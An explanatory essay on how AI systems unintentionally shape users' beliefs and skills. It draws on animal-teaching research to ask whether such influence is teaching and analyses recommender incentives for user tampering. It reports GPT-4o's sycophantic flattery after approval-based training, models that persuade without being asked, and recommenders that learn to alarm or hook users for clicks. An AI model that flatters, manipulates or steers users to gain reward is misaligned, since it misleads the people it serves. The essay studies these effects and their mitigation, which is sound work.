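# Unintended influence of AI systems on what users learn and believe, and how to detect it

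## What counts as unintended influence on a learner

People learn from software that answers their questions, corrects their drafts and picks what they read or watch next, and some of what they learn is not what they came for. Unintended influence is a change in a person's beliefs, knowledge, skills or habits that an AI system causes and that nobody set as a goal. Most of the research concerns language models and recommender systems. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that has learned to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products to show each user, often by predicting what that user will click on or keep watching.

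Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a plain summary of the Seattle General Strike of 1919. Every fact in the answer is correct, but the user comes away with a slightly different opinion of strikes than they would have after reading a different accurate text. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this on 1,912 people in the United States, who read about the strike and about a student protest movement of 1968. Some read Wikipedia's account, and others read summaries by GPT-4o, a 2024 model since superseded, which wrote in the role of a historian and teacher and had no instruction to take a side. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), the GPT-4o readers averaged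 3.57 and the Wikipedia readers 3.47.

### Compared with what, and by how much

A gap of a tenth of a point could easily come from differences between the people who read each text. To address this, the researchers ran a randomised experiment, in which chance decided who read which text. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in their politics, their schooling and even traits nobody thought to measure, so a gap too wide to be explained by chance must come from the texts. Chance alone would produce a gap as wide as this one less than one time in twenty.

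The people who get the ordinary alternative, or nothing at all, form the control group. Their results supply the baseline, which is what a person would have believed or learned without the system, or with some named alternative to it. The same person beforehand is an unreliable baseline because people change anyway, and many of the changes are good, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. For a recommender system, "without the system" could mean random posts, posts in order of date, a competitor's recommender, or no platform at all, and each would give a different estimate of how much the system had changed its users.

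The history experiment used Wikipedia as its named alternative. Karell, Shu and colleagues say in a companion paper, *Generating the Past* (2025), that they do not regard Wikipedia or any other source as unbiased. They chose it because people consult it. The tenth of a point is therefore a difference between readers of two texts, and one could just as correctly say that Wikipedia left its readers more conservative than GPT-4o did. The experiment had no group that read nothing, which would have shown how far each text moved people from their initial views.

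Points on different questionnaires are hard to compare, so researchers often report an effect size called Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary around their average. Shu and colleagues report a difference of 0.10 points and a d of 0.14, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. If opinions had varied half as much, the same difference would have given a d of about 0.28. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.14 means that the average GPT-4o reader scored higher than about 56% of the Wikipedia readers, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

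The effect on any one reader is small. It might add up across the very large number of people who ask chatbots such questions, but only if it lasts, and the experiment measured opinions immediately after reading. Carry-over is an effect that is still present when the person works without the system. Detecting it requires testing people when they can't use the system, preferably some time later.

### What a user can acquire

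A learner's knowledge and beliefs can change in different ways. Knowledge here means whatever a test can mark right or wrong, which excludes beliefs about matters such as the proper use of strikes. Karell and colleagues used the same two events and the same kinds of summary as the opinion experiment, but asked readers factual questions. Readers of the AI summaries answered more of them correctly than readers of Wikipedia (d = 0.48). If scores were normally distributed, the average AI reader outscored about 68% of the Wikipedia group. Both papers report a final sample of 1,912, so the same people may well have learned more facts and shifted slightly in their politics in one sitting. An evaluation that looked only at test scores would have shown that the summaries helped people learn, but missed the political shift.

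A skill is something a person can do unaided, and the worry here is that people will lose it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by about 6% three months after AI support was introduced. Because this is a before-and-after comparison, other changes in the doctors or their workplaces could have contributed to the drop. But the study does measure the right thing, which is performance without AI.

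Habits of language or judgement are things a person does without deciding to, such as using a chatbot's stock phrases or accepting the first suggestion on the screen. The same report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI system had proposed. They were less likely to fix a wrong label when fixing it took extra effort, or when they thought well of AI. This reliance on the AI would count as an acquired habit only if it carried over to their next task, which is a separate question.

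### How systems adapt, and four routes to influence

Everyone in the default group read the same GPT-4o summaries, which shifted the group's average opinion even though the text did not adapt to its readers. Many systems do adapt, and they can change with their users on three timescales.

An AI system adapts to its users fastest within a single conversation. What the user types becomes part of the model's input, so a stated opinion can affect the next answer without changing the model. Over weeks, a chatbot with stored memory carries notes about the user from one conversation into later ones. The slowest adaptation happens through training. After a model has learned from text, developers collect people's ratings of its answers, or their choices between pairs of answers, and adjust the model towards what scores well. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The adjusted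 model can influence people other than those who rated its answers.

None of the following four routes requires anybody to aim at changing the user.

1. Latent bias: the model's default output has a slant that it picked up in training, and readers absorb some of it.
2. Agreement with the user: the system hands back an opinion the user already holds, and the user grows surer of it.
3. Optimisation for approval or engagement: training favours whatever earns good ratings or longer use, and changing the user can be one way of earning them.
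4. Doing the work: the system completes a task from which the user would have learned something.

The history summaries are an example of the first route. For the second, there is evidence that models lean towards the beliefs users express. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) found that language models sided with the user's stated belief more than half the time on several topics, with significant effects for climate change and freedom of speech, among others. An explicit instruction to support or challenge a position influenced the models considerably more than the user's belief did. These results cover what models write, and studies with human subjects are needed to measure how much an agreeable answer hardens the reader's opinion.

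The third route can produce the second. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to make its default personality more intuitive and effective, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model turned out to be sycophantic, meaning it tended to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI's longer account, *expanding on sycophancy*, describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Willison (2025) quotes the company's early diagnosis that together these changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. This is OpenAI's assessment of its own product, and it concerns how the model behaved rather than what users came to believe. Still, it is among the best-documented cases of a designer getting a result it did not intend.

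Engagement works in a similar way for recommender systems. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender that steers people into a long video series, which they keep watching because they have already spent hours on it. Training that rewards viewing time can lead to this strategy without anyone at the company having thought of it.

In the fourth route, unlike the others, the system may do exactly what the user wanted. Bengio and colleagues use the term cognitive offloading for handing mental work to a tool or another person. Offloading frees attention for other things, and any harm appears only when the person has to work without the tool. A student who asks a chatbot for a proof and gets a correct one has what they asked for, but may have missed the practice of working it out.

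### Good, bad and neither

Bengio and colleagues judge that much of the influence AI-generated content has on people is benign or even beneficial. The gain in factual recall from the history summaries is an example, though whether the model *taught* those readers depends on whether teaching requires an intention to teach. Some researchers have proposed a stricter standard that treats all intentional influence by an AI system as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this would classify a program as manipulative for ordering maths exercises so that students learn more, even though the program must change students' beliefs to be useful. People can also ask to be influenced, for instance by telling a recommender they want to see more mathematics.

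Showing that an influence is harmful requires a separate argument after the measurement. An experiment can establish that opinions moved by a tenth of a point, but not whether the movement corrected an earlier error, introduced a new one, or amounted to the ordinary difference between two competent historians.

### Three senses of "intended"

People who dispute whether a system "meant" to influence someone tend to conflate three matters: what the designer wanted, what the system's behaviour depends on, and what happened to the user.

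The designer's intention is the aim of the people in a position to set one, such as the company that trains the model or the person who writes its instructions. Functional intent is a property of the system and concerns how its behaviour comes about. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour bears on some objective. In other words, the behaviour depends on its expected effect. They stress that this implies nothing about minds or moral status. The third concept is the effect on the user, which a randomised experiment measures.

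The Seattle strike, with some hypothetical changes, provides a case of each without the others. The default summary had an effect, although no one had instructed GPT-4o to tilt it and nothing in the experiment suggests that the wording depended on a forecast of how readers would react. We can't be sure that the designer didn't intend the tilt. Shu and colleagues note that some biases in models arise unintentionally while developers introduce others on purpose, and we can't tell the two apart from an experiment on readers.

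In another arm of the experiment, the researchers deliberately induced a conservative framing, but it had no detectable effect on liberal readers.

Illustrating functional intent alone requires an invented case. A hypothetical chatbot drafts several accounts of the strike, predicts which one will make the reader more sympathetic to the strikers, and sends it because sympathetic readers have tended to give better ratings. Its designers wanted good ratings and had no view about strikes. The reader was already fully sympathetic and does not change in any way.

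Real systems can be harder to classify. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) examines when language models try to persuade people without being asked. Steering a model towards a persona by altering its internal activations did not reliably increase unprompted persuasion. Further training on examples did, and when those examples showed persuasion only on harmless topics, the model still became more inclined to persuade on controversial and harmful ones. The persuasion was intended in the sense that someone chose the training examples, but those examples did not include the topics it spread to. A greater inclination to persuade also does not show that the model plans around the reader's reaction.

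As a way to test for functional intent, Carroll and colleagues discuss a proposal by Kenton and colleagues, who treat a system as an agent if it would change its behaviour were its actions to affect the world differently. To apply this to the history summaries, a researcher would change how readers respond, give the system a chance to adjust, and check whether the slant changes too. A slant left over from the training text should not change. There is no agreement yet on how to run such tests on language models, whose internal picture of the world, if that is the right phrase, cannot be inspected directly. But if the definition left out functional intent, a one-time accident would count the same as a pattern the system reliably repeats.

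## Whether influence without intention is teaching

An ant that leads a nest mate to food changes what the nest mate knows, but nobody can find out whether the leader meant to. Biologists therefore define teaching functionally, by what a behaviour does for a learner, without reference to the teacher's mind. Many psychologists instead use a mentalistic definition, which requires the teacher to intend that the learner learn. If the biologists are right, a system with no intentions could teach. But their definitions require more than someone learning something new, and much of the unintended influence that AI systems have on people does not meet them.

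### Caro and Hauser's three criteria

The established functional definition of teaching comes from Caro and Hauser (1992), in *Is there teaching in nonhuman animals?* They complained that narrow definitions, mostly derived from watching human adults with infants, had left simpler forms of teaching in other species unstudied. Their own three-part definition, which Taylor (2021) quotes in full in *Evidence for Teaching in an Australian Songbird*, involves a knowledgeable individual and a naive one, who lacks the knowledge or skill in question.

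1. Naive observer: the knowledgeable individual modifies its behaviour only in the presence of the naive one.
2. Cost: the change costs the knowledgeable individual something, or at least brings it no immediate benefit.
3. Learning: as a result, the naive individual gains knowledge or a skill earlier, faster or more efficiently than it otherwise would, or gains something it would never have learned at all.

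The naive-observer criterion excludes animals that others merely copy. A young bird, for example, may learn a song from an adult that would have sung it anyway. To show that an animal meets the criterion, a researcher also has to watch it around animals that already have the skill, and Taylor points out that some reports of animal teaching don't include this observation.

The cost criterion helps to establish why the behaviour exists. If the behaviour brought the animal an immediate meal, that would be enough to explain it. Caldwell, Renner and Atkinson (2017) argue in *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* that when the behaviour leaves the teacher worse off and demonstrably benefits the learner, natural selection probably favoured it because of its effect on others' learning.

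The learning criterion requires a lasting effect as well as a baseline. Adult golden lion tamarins, which are small Brazilian monkeys, call juveniles over to places where prey is hidden. In *Food-Offering Calls in Wild Golden Lion Tamarins*, Troisi, Hoppitt and colleagues (2018) gave some groups a box of bananas while playing recorded calls beside it, and gave other groups the same box in silence. Because the calls might only have made the box more noticeable at the time, the researchers returned six months later and offered the box to all the groups without calls to test for a lasting difference. They had only seven juveniles to compare and warned readers to interpret the findings with caution.

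According to Taylor, none of the many candidate cases that Caro and Hauser reviewed in 1992 exactly fitted their definition of teaching. By 2018, Troisi and colleagues counted four species that met it: an ant, the meerkat and two birds.

### Ants that lead and meerkats that hand over scorpions

In tandem running, one *Temnothorax albipennis* ant leads another from the nest to food. The leader slows down while the follower learns the route, and continues only after the follower taps it on the back, as Scientific American's *Teacher Ants Show Students the Way to Food* describes. Franks and Richardson (2006) argued in *Teaching in tandem-running ants* that this is teaching, and the first known case outside humans in which teacher and pupil each respond to the other.

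Richardson filmed laboratory ant colonies with a sugar solution about 15 centimetres from the nest. Leading a follower took four times as long as travelling alone, according to Science News' *Little Professor*, so the teacher lost time by teaching. The followers also learned. According to Live Science's *Ant School*, they generally returned by a faster and straighter path than the leader had taken before the run, and they often went on to lead others.

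Sometimes an ant picks up its nest mate and carries it to the food, which is three times faster than a tandem run. Carried ants do not learn the way, possibly because they travel upside down and backwards. Carrying is close to a control condition, since both methods get the second ant to the food but only the tandem run leaves it able to find the food by itself. A chatbot that gives a student a finished proof is doing something like carrying.

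Leadbeater, Raine and Chittka (2006), in *Social learning*, called the ant work perhaps the most controlled study of animal teaching so far, but thought it left open how teaching formally differs from other communication. One answer, which Caldwell and colleagues attribute to the psychologist Csibra, is that the ants pass on only a single fact about a particular place, while a human teacher can convey knowledge that also applies elsewhere. Other critics argued that a teacher must know how much the pupil knows. In the National Wildlife Federation article *Do Animals Teach?*, the biologist Alex Thornton said these critics had "moved the goal posts" because the idea of ants teaching affronted them. Franks and Richardson then published a second study reporting that the leading ants did evaluate their followers.

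Meerkat pups must learn to eat scorpions, and trial and error could kill them. In *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy*, Hewlett and Roulette (2016) describe how adults give the youngest pups dead scorpions, then scorpions with the stinger removed, then live ones. The adults give up nutritious food and spend time supervising, and they gain nothing immediately. But the pups are kin, and in *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity*, Burdett, Dean and Ronfard (2017) judge that the benefit to relatives outweighs what the adults give up.

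Adult meerkats decide what prey to bring pups by listening to their calls, which change as the pups grow. When experimenters played recordings of older pups, adults gave young pups prey that could still defend itself. Recordings of younger pups had the opposite effect. So a meerkat can fit its teaching to the learner's stage by responding to a sound, without any idea of what the pup can do. Similarly, when a chatbot simplifies its answer for a person who writes like a beginner, the change may be useful, but it isn't evidence that the system has worked out what that person knows.

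Hoppitt and colleagues (2008) regard the ant and meerkat studies as the empirical standard for research on animal teaching.

### Hens that see their chicks eating the wrong food

When a hen finds food, she calls and pecks in a way that draws her chicks to it. Nicol and Pope tested whether this display depends on what the chicks seem to know (reviewed in Edgar, Held and colleagues, 2016, *Influences of Maternal Care on Chicken Welfare*). They gave hens two foods of different colours and made one of them unpalatable with quinine. They trained half of each brood to eat the same colour as the hen and the other half to eat the opposite colour. When a hen then saw chicks pecking at the colour she had found unpalatable, she pecked more at food and pecked and scratched more at the ground.

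The hen could see chicks in both cases, so their presence alone cannot explain the difference. She also wasn't reacting to signs of disgust such as head shaking or beak wiping. She seems to have combined what she knew about the food with what she saw the chicks choose. Researchers can use this design to study AI systems by varying what a user appears to know.

Edgar and colleagues find strong evidence that the hen's display meets the naive-observer criterion and weaker evidence that it meets the other two. The display delays the hen's meal and increases competition for the food, which could count as a disadvantage to her. Researchers still needed to test whether the chicks changed their feeding in response.

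### Definitions that require intention

Hewlett and Roulette quote two mentalistic definitions of teaching. Kruger and Tomasello define it as behaviour in which one animal "intends that another learn some skill" or acquire information it did not have. Strauss and Ziv define it as an intentional activity whose purpose is to increase the knowledge of someone who lacks it, has only part of it, or holds a false belief. Their definition also requires theory of mind, the ability to represent what someone else believes and recognise that it may be wrong.

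A mentalistic definition of teaching includes teaching that fails. A functional definition requires a gain in knowledge, so a lecturer whose students learn nothing has not taught, as Brandl, Mace and Heyes (2023) note in *The cultural evolution of teaching*. Most people would say the lecturer taught, but badly.

A definition of teaching that requires intention is hard to apply to anything that cannot reliably report its intentions. Taylor objects that mentalistic approaches therefore exclude animals by default. Software is in much the same position, even though a chatbot will readily produce a sentence about its intentions. Small children are also hard to classify, because they can have something like an intention to teach while paying hardly any attention to what the learner knows. Three-year-olds show other children how to play a game, but they tend to take their own teaching as proof that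 the other child has mastered it. Brandl and colleagues give the example "I know that he learnt it because I taught him!"

The psychologists Gergely and Csibra describe a form of teaching that requires neither intent nor theory of mind. In natural pedagogy, as they call it, adults use eye contact, pointing or an infant's name to mark something as worth learning.

### Definitions by what the behaviour is for

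Caro and Hauser's criteria help a researcher recognise teaching but don't explain what teaching is. *How to learn about teaching* (Kline, 2015) defines it as "behaviour that evolved to facilitate learning in others". *The evolution of teaching* (Thornton and Raihani, 2008) defines it as "a form of cooperative behaviour which functions to promote learning in others". Suppose a meerkat drops an injured scorpion by accident and a pup learns a skill from it. By Kline's definition, the meerkat has not taught the pup, because the drop did not evolve to help pups learn.

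Under Kline's definition, even quite modest behaviour can count as teaching, as long as it has the right history. Brandl and colleagues list five types: letting a learner watch closely, making a task easier or safer, drawing attention to an object, responding to good and bad performance, and explaining or demonstrating. The meerkats that disarm scorpions are making a task safer. Only explaining or demonstrating resembles what most people picture when they hear that a chatbot teaches.

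Caldwell and colleagues find both definitions useful but think that neither covers all human teaching. Each suits behaviour that genetic or cultural selection has shaped through its results. Much human teaching has had no such feedback. A person explaining a newly invented technique cannot rely on a routine that persisted because it worked, and instead acts on a belief about what will help the learner, which may be unfounded. Caldwell and colleagues conclude that teaching can arise from a history of successful function or from an intention to transmit knowledge, and that the two often occur together. The special way adults speak to infants may be a human example of teaching that arises from such a history without the intention.

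This position seems the most workable, although each half has its own difficulty. Intention is still as hard to verify, and biologists have to reconstruct a history of success for meerkats from present advantages and disadvantages. The history should be easier to establish for software, at least for the developer, who can look up what the training rewarded.

In *Why do we teach?*, Pensiero (2026) raises the possibility that human teaching is a by-product of evolved abilities to cooperate, read one another's minds and communicate. If so, a strictly genetic reading of Kline's definition would wrongly exclude human teaching. Brandl and colleagues argue instead that teaching evolved culturally and that children learn to teach from the people around them. This would avoid the problem, because a practice could then have a history of success even if there is no gene for it.

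Byrne and Rapaport think Caro and Hauser's criteria are too restrictive, a charge that Thornton and McAuliffe (2012) answer in *Teaching can teach us a lot*. Taylor suggests asking how much human teaching could satisfy the criteria. A paid tutor who gives every pupil the same lesson would struggle to meet at least one of them. Other critics would make the criteria stricter by adding conditions about the teacher's knowledge of the pupil. Taylor warns that such refinements risk "intentionality creep", in which claims about minds gradually return to a definition meant to avoid them.

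### What counts as a cost for software

The researchers above wrote these definitions for animals and people. Applying them to chatbots and recommenders is an extrapolation, and the researchers have not endorsed any of the conclusions below.

One premise of the extrapolation is that training is a kind of selection. Caldwell and colleagues read the definitions of Kline and of Thornton and Raihani as covering "any kind of outcome-driven selection". Training on ratings or test scores fits that description because it strengthens behaviour that produced a particular outcome. So it makes sense to look for the outcome that training favoured, much as a biologist looks for the outcome that natural selection favoured in meerkats.

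The cost criterion is harder to apply to software. An animal loses time or food, or puts itself in danger. Several things could count as the equivalent for software, and the result depends on which one is used.

The most literal cost of teaching is computing power. A long explanation uses more of it than a short one, but so does a long answer that teaches nothing, and the company pays for both. Another possible cost is lost business, because people who learn to manage alone may visit less often. But the company would bear that cost too, which would make the company, rather than the AI system, the teacher.

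The nearest equivalent to biological fitness is the reward a system receives in training, because that reward determines which behaviour persists. But applying the criterion literally to reward gives absurd results. A tutor rewarded in training for pupils' progress benefits whenever it teaches well, so it would fail the criterion because it had the right goal. A model whose training has finished receives no reward, so everything it wrote would pass, including flattery.

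Meerkats do eventually benefit from teaching pups, through their relatives, but they get no immediate benefit that would arrive even if the pup learned nothing. For software, the corresponding test is whether the training reward depended on the learner learning. A tutor scored on learning gains passes, but a chatbot scored on approval fails, because an agreeable answer that taught nothing would also have earned approval. Under this reading, Caro and Hauser's criterion still provides evidence of what a behaviour is for, but it no longer requires sacrifice, and a strict follower of theirs could reasonably reject that change.

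### Four systems

The table shows how the definitions apply to four simplified types of system, which real products mix. The first is a model with fixed output, which gives every reader the same text and was trained without regard to how readers reacted. The others are a chatbot tuned on user approval, a tutor trained on measured learning gains, and a recommender trained to maximise engagement, such as viewing time. Each verdict is about the system itself, not the people who built it.

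| System | Caro and Hauser's criteria, with cost read as above | Selected because it helps others learn | Intends that the learner learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with fixed output | No. Readers may learn faster, but experts and novices get the same text. | No. Readers' learning had no part in shaping the output. | No. Nothing in its behaviour depends on whether anyone learns. |
| Chatbot tuned on user approval | Mostly no. It may adjust to a novice, but approval can arrive without learning. | In part. Some users approve because they have learned something. | Not shown. Adjusting to a user is compatible with aiming only to please. |
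| Tutor trained on learning gains | Yes, if it changes its help only for pupils who need it and they learn more than they would have without it. | Yes, if the scores measure what pupils can do unaided. | Not shown, though its designers do intend it. |
| Engagement-driven recommender | No. It responds to what holds attention, and viewing time rewards it either way. | Not for knowledge. Possibly for habits that keep people watching. | Not shown. A plan to hold attention would not be a plan to teach. |

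On the two-way account from Caldwell and colleagues, a system teaches if it has either an intention to teach or a suitable history (the last two columns). The tutor qualifies through its history, whether or not it intends to teach. The model with fixed output has neither, so it does not qualify, even where its text is excellent. A person who gives that text to a class in order to teach them does qualify, because they intend to teach, and so does someone who writes a textbook.

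The verdict on the approval-tuned chatbot is the least secure. One could argue that it satisfies the naive-observer criterion, since it explains things when people ask, and people mostly ask about what they don't know. A question would then play the same role as a pup's call does for a meerkat. That is a fair argument for questions that reveal ignorance, but experts also ask questions to check a detail or save typing. A chatbot that explained the basics to them would be responding to the request rather than to a lack of knowledge. Only comparing its responses to experts and novices would settle whether it meets the criterion, and Taylor finds this comparison missing from some reports on animals.

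Whether an AI tutor counts as teaching depends on how well its developer measures pupils' progress. If the developer measures progress while the tutor is still helping, training may favour a tutor that supplies the answers, which improves pupils' assisted performance but may not improve what they can do alone. Experiments can test whether AI tutoring improves unaided work.

No one has shown that any of the four systems intends its users to learn, partly because mentalistic definitions of teaching are hard to satisfy. A tutor that predicted how a pupil would respond to several explanations, and chose the one likely to teach most, would have functional intent as described in the previous section. A broad reading of Kruger and Tomasello's wording might include it. People could still dispute whether it met Strauss and Ziv's requirement of theory of mind, because it is unclear whether predicting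 a pupil's errors is the same as representing the pupil's beliefs.

### Whether instilling a false belief can be teaching

Caro and Hauser's definition of teaching requires the learner to acquire knowledge or a skill, and knowledge, as ordinarily understood, must be true. A system that convinces people of something false has therefore not taught them, even if it does so quickly and adapts carefully to them. Shifts in opinion do not count as teaching either. GPT-4o's history summaries shifted readers' opinions and increased their factual knowledge. Only the increase in knowledge could qualify as teaching, and it does not, because the summaries did not vary with what the readers knew.

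"Learning" in Kline's definition is more permissive. Psychologists commonly use the word for any lasting change that comes from experience, so a child can learn that whales are fish. If a tutor is trained on test scores and one entry in the answer key is wrong, training favours the explanation that gets pupils to give that wrong answer, just as it favours explanations that get them to give right answers on other items. The tutor is probably better described as teaching something false on that item, because its developers made a mistake about what is true. It would be strange to say instead that it stops teaching for one item and then starts again.

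Sincere human teachers often pass on false beliefs, and mentalistic definitions handle these cases well. A teacher with an outdated textbook is still teaching, because they intend to increase their pupils' knowledge even though they partly fail. A liar has no such intention and so is not teaching by Strauss and Ziv's definition. Thornton and Raihani would also exclude the liar, because misleading someone is not cooperative behaviour. In each case the learner runs the same risk of being misled. Burdett and colleagues count this risk among the drawbacks of seeking instruction, and mention fishermen in Hawaii who told only close family where the good fishing grounds were.

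Even if a strict definition of teaching excludes false beliefs, AI systems still pass them on to users. The definition only determines what to call the process, so it should not reassure us.

### Whether a by-product of pleasing users has a teaching function

Hewlett and Roulette say that teaching cannot be a by-product of another activity. In their example, someone in a forager camp sees a poisonous snake and yells "snake". Others may learn from this, but the person yelled to warn them. Pensiero reports a similar view from the anthropologist David Lancy, who does not count an activity as teaching if learning is a secondary effect of it. On this view, a parent who buys a toy tool kit to keep a child busy has not taught the child to use tools.

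Much of what people pick up from a chatbot trained on approval is a side effect of the answers that earn good ratings. For example, a user might state an opinion, get agreement and become surer of it. Training favours the agreement because the user rates it well, and would favour it just as much if the user's confidence stayed the same. The change in belief therefore has no function, for teaching or for anything else.

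The case is different when a user gives a good rating because an explanation finally made sense, since the learning then led to the approval. Had the explanation taught nothing, the rating would have been worse, and over many such ratings training would favour answers that help people understand. That comes close to a teaching function, even though the developer asked only for approval. The snake example doesn't cover this case, because the warning would have been just as good if nobody had learned anything about snakes.

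The same reasoning makes the recommender more troubling than the table might suggest. A recommender that gets people hooked on a long video series is rewarded for that change in the viewer, so the change has a function. Kline's wording could arguably cover this, if acquiring a habit counts as learning. Thornton and Raihani's would not, unless the recommender and the viewer count as cooperating.

A chatbot's ability to explain things is a by-product of learning to predict text, and human teaching may likewise be a by-product of cooperation, as Pensiero argues. This similarity does not show that chatbots teach, because Pensiero is concerned with where the human capacity to teach came from, whereas Hewlett and Roulette are concerned with what a particular act is for. A person can use a capacity that evolved for something else with the intention of teaching. For its explanations to count as teaching,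 a chatbot would need either a similar intention, which nobody has demonstrated, or a training history in which helping people learn was part of what was rewarded.

Approval is an unreliable guide to that history because people can feel that they have understood something when they haven't, and a thumbs-up doesn't distinguish the two cases. Training on such clicks could favour explanations that are clear or ones that only feel clear. Finding out which requires testing what the users learned.

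## How training can reward influence that nobody planned

Suppose a recommender shows each visitor two items in a row and earns a point for every click. Visitors click on a calm item with probability 0.6 and on an alarming one with probability 0.5. But an alarming item leaves them on edge, which raises the probability that they click on a second alarming item to 0.8.

| First item | Second item | Expected clicks |
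|---|---|---|
| Calm | Calm | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |
| Calm | Alarming | 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 |
| Alarming | Calm | 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 |
| Alarming | Alarming | 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 |

A learner that maximises only the next click shows a calm item first, because the chance of a click is 0.6, compared with 0.5 for an alarming item, and then shows another calm one. A learner that maximises clicks over both items shows two alarming ones, because it loses 0.1 expected clicks on the first item but gains 0.2 on the second.

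Neither learner represents the visitor's mood. The two-step learner could consist of four running averages, one for each pair of items, and a rule for choosing the highest. Training still gives it an incentive for influence, meaning that changing the user raises the system's reward. Whether this incentive exists depends on the click probabilities. If an alarming item raised the chance of a click on the next alarming item only to 0.65, the alarming pair would earn 1.15 clicks and both learners would show only calm items.

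### Paths from action to reward

A causal influence diagram shows where an incentive like this could arise. Squares represent the system's decisions, circles represent other variables in the world, and diamonds represent rewards. Arrows run from causes to effects. Everitt and colleagues, who developed the technique, say a system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable when a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that variable, to a reward.

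In the click example, the designer intended the path that runs from the first item to the first click and then to the reward. Another path runs from the first item to the visitor's mood, then to the second click and the reward. If the designer trained the system to choose each item only for its own click, the second click would no longer count towards the first decision, so the path through the visitor's mood would no longer be part of what the system optimises.

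Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) point out in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* that it is easy to leave the user out of the diagram. A recommender usually records clicks and likes, and its designers treat that record as the state of the world. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a variable for the user's hidden opinions. Recommendations can change those opinions, and the opinions affect later clicks, so the diagram contains an instrumental control incentive on the user.

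A path of this kind shows only that influence could be rewarded. Kasirzadeh and Evans call influence on the user "learnable" if the system can change the user's opinions and would get more reward by doing so. They say a system "exploits" this opportunity if its recommendations differ from those the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. In that world, the second alarming item in the click example would still have a probability of 0.5, and the two-step learner would show two calm items. Since it actually shows two alarming ones, it is exploiting its influence. This comparison requires constructing the hypothetical world, but not attributing intentions to the learner.

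Drawing the diagram also takes judgement. In their 2023 review, Carroll and colleagues note that it is often unclear which variables a diagram should contain, or where a person's beliefs end and their preferences begin. At the time, they knew of no work that had applied the technique to language models.

### How an outer loop can reveal an incentive

A news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by making its users more predictable. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that a learning system causes in its own future inputs. A recommender could cause such a shift by changing individual users' interests, or by leading some kinds of user to leave while others stay. The shift can also be desirable, as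 when a collision alarm changes its own future inputs by helping drivers avoid crashes.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve the system's score. The incentive is revealed if the system would learn the behaviour given enough training and capacity, and hidden if it would not. It is pursued if the system actually behaves that way. In the click example, an incentive to alarm visitors is present for both learners but hidden from the one that optimises only for the next click. Developers often rely on keeping incentives hidden and may not realise it, so a change in training can reveal one.

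Krueger and colleagues built two tiny problems to find out when this happens. They call them "unit tests", a programmer's term for a small check on one piece of code. Each problem offers an intended way to score well and another way that works by changing the problem. Both are simple enough that a learner should pursue the incentive to change the problem if training reveals it.

In one test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers. Both average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. But a guess above 0.5 for one makes the other less variable, and so easier to predict, at the next step. The test is designed to reward these wrong guesses, and the learner fails to the extent that it makes them.

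The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. Training counts only the current round, so the learner is supposed to defect. It fails if it mostly cooperates, because cooperating here means giving up some reward now to change what comes later.

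With ordinary training, the learners almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training as an outer loop, a second learning process that operates on the results of the first. It runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the lowest-scoring 20% with copies of the highest-scoring 20% and randomly changes settings such as learning speed. The scoring stayed the same, and each learner still trained on the current round alone. But with large populations and short intervals, the learners often failed.

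The click example suggests why. Suppose a company runs many one-step learners, and a few happen to show alarming items. The outer loop compares learners by total clicks per visitor, which average 1.3 for those showing alarming items and 1.2 for those showing calm ones. It therefore copies the learners that show alarming items, although no individual learner was trained to accept an early loss for a later gain.

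Krueger and colleagues found that a short-sighted learner can fail even without an outer loop. In their tests, Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much each action is worth, failed the prisoner's dilemma test in 10 of 30 runs from a specially chosen starting point. A learner that is cooperating now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so its estimates credit cooperation with points that the earlier move earned. Something similar could happen with clicks. A learner that nearly always shows alarming items would record an average click rate of about 0.65 on them, halfway between 0.5 and 0.8. Because that is higher than 0.6, it would keep showing them, while a learner that began with calm items would have no reason to switch.

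Rewarding only immediate results therefore does not reliably prevent influence. Carroll and colleagues suggest that routinely retraining and adjusting a recommender might act as an outer loop if the company keeps whichever versions make the most money in the long run.

Krueger and colleagues propose a mitigation called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that they do not benefit from the changes they cause. Suppose an alarming learner and a calm one each show one item to a visitor and then trade visitors. The alarming learner's second visitor has seen only a calm item, so the learner's reward is 0.5 both times, a total of 1.0, while the calm learner's total is 1.2. The outer loop would now copy the calm learner. Context swapping reduced failures in both unit tests to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was groups of ten learners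 with the shortest interval, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

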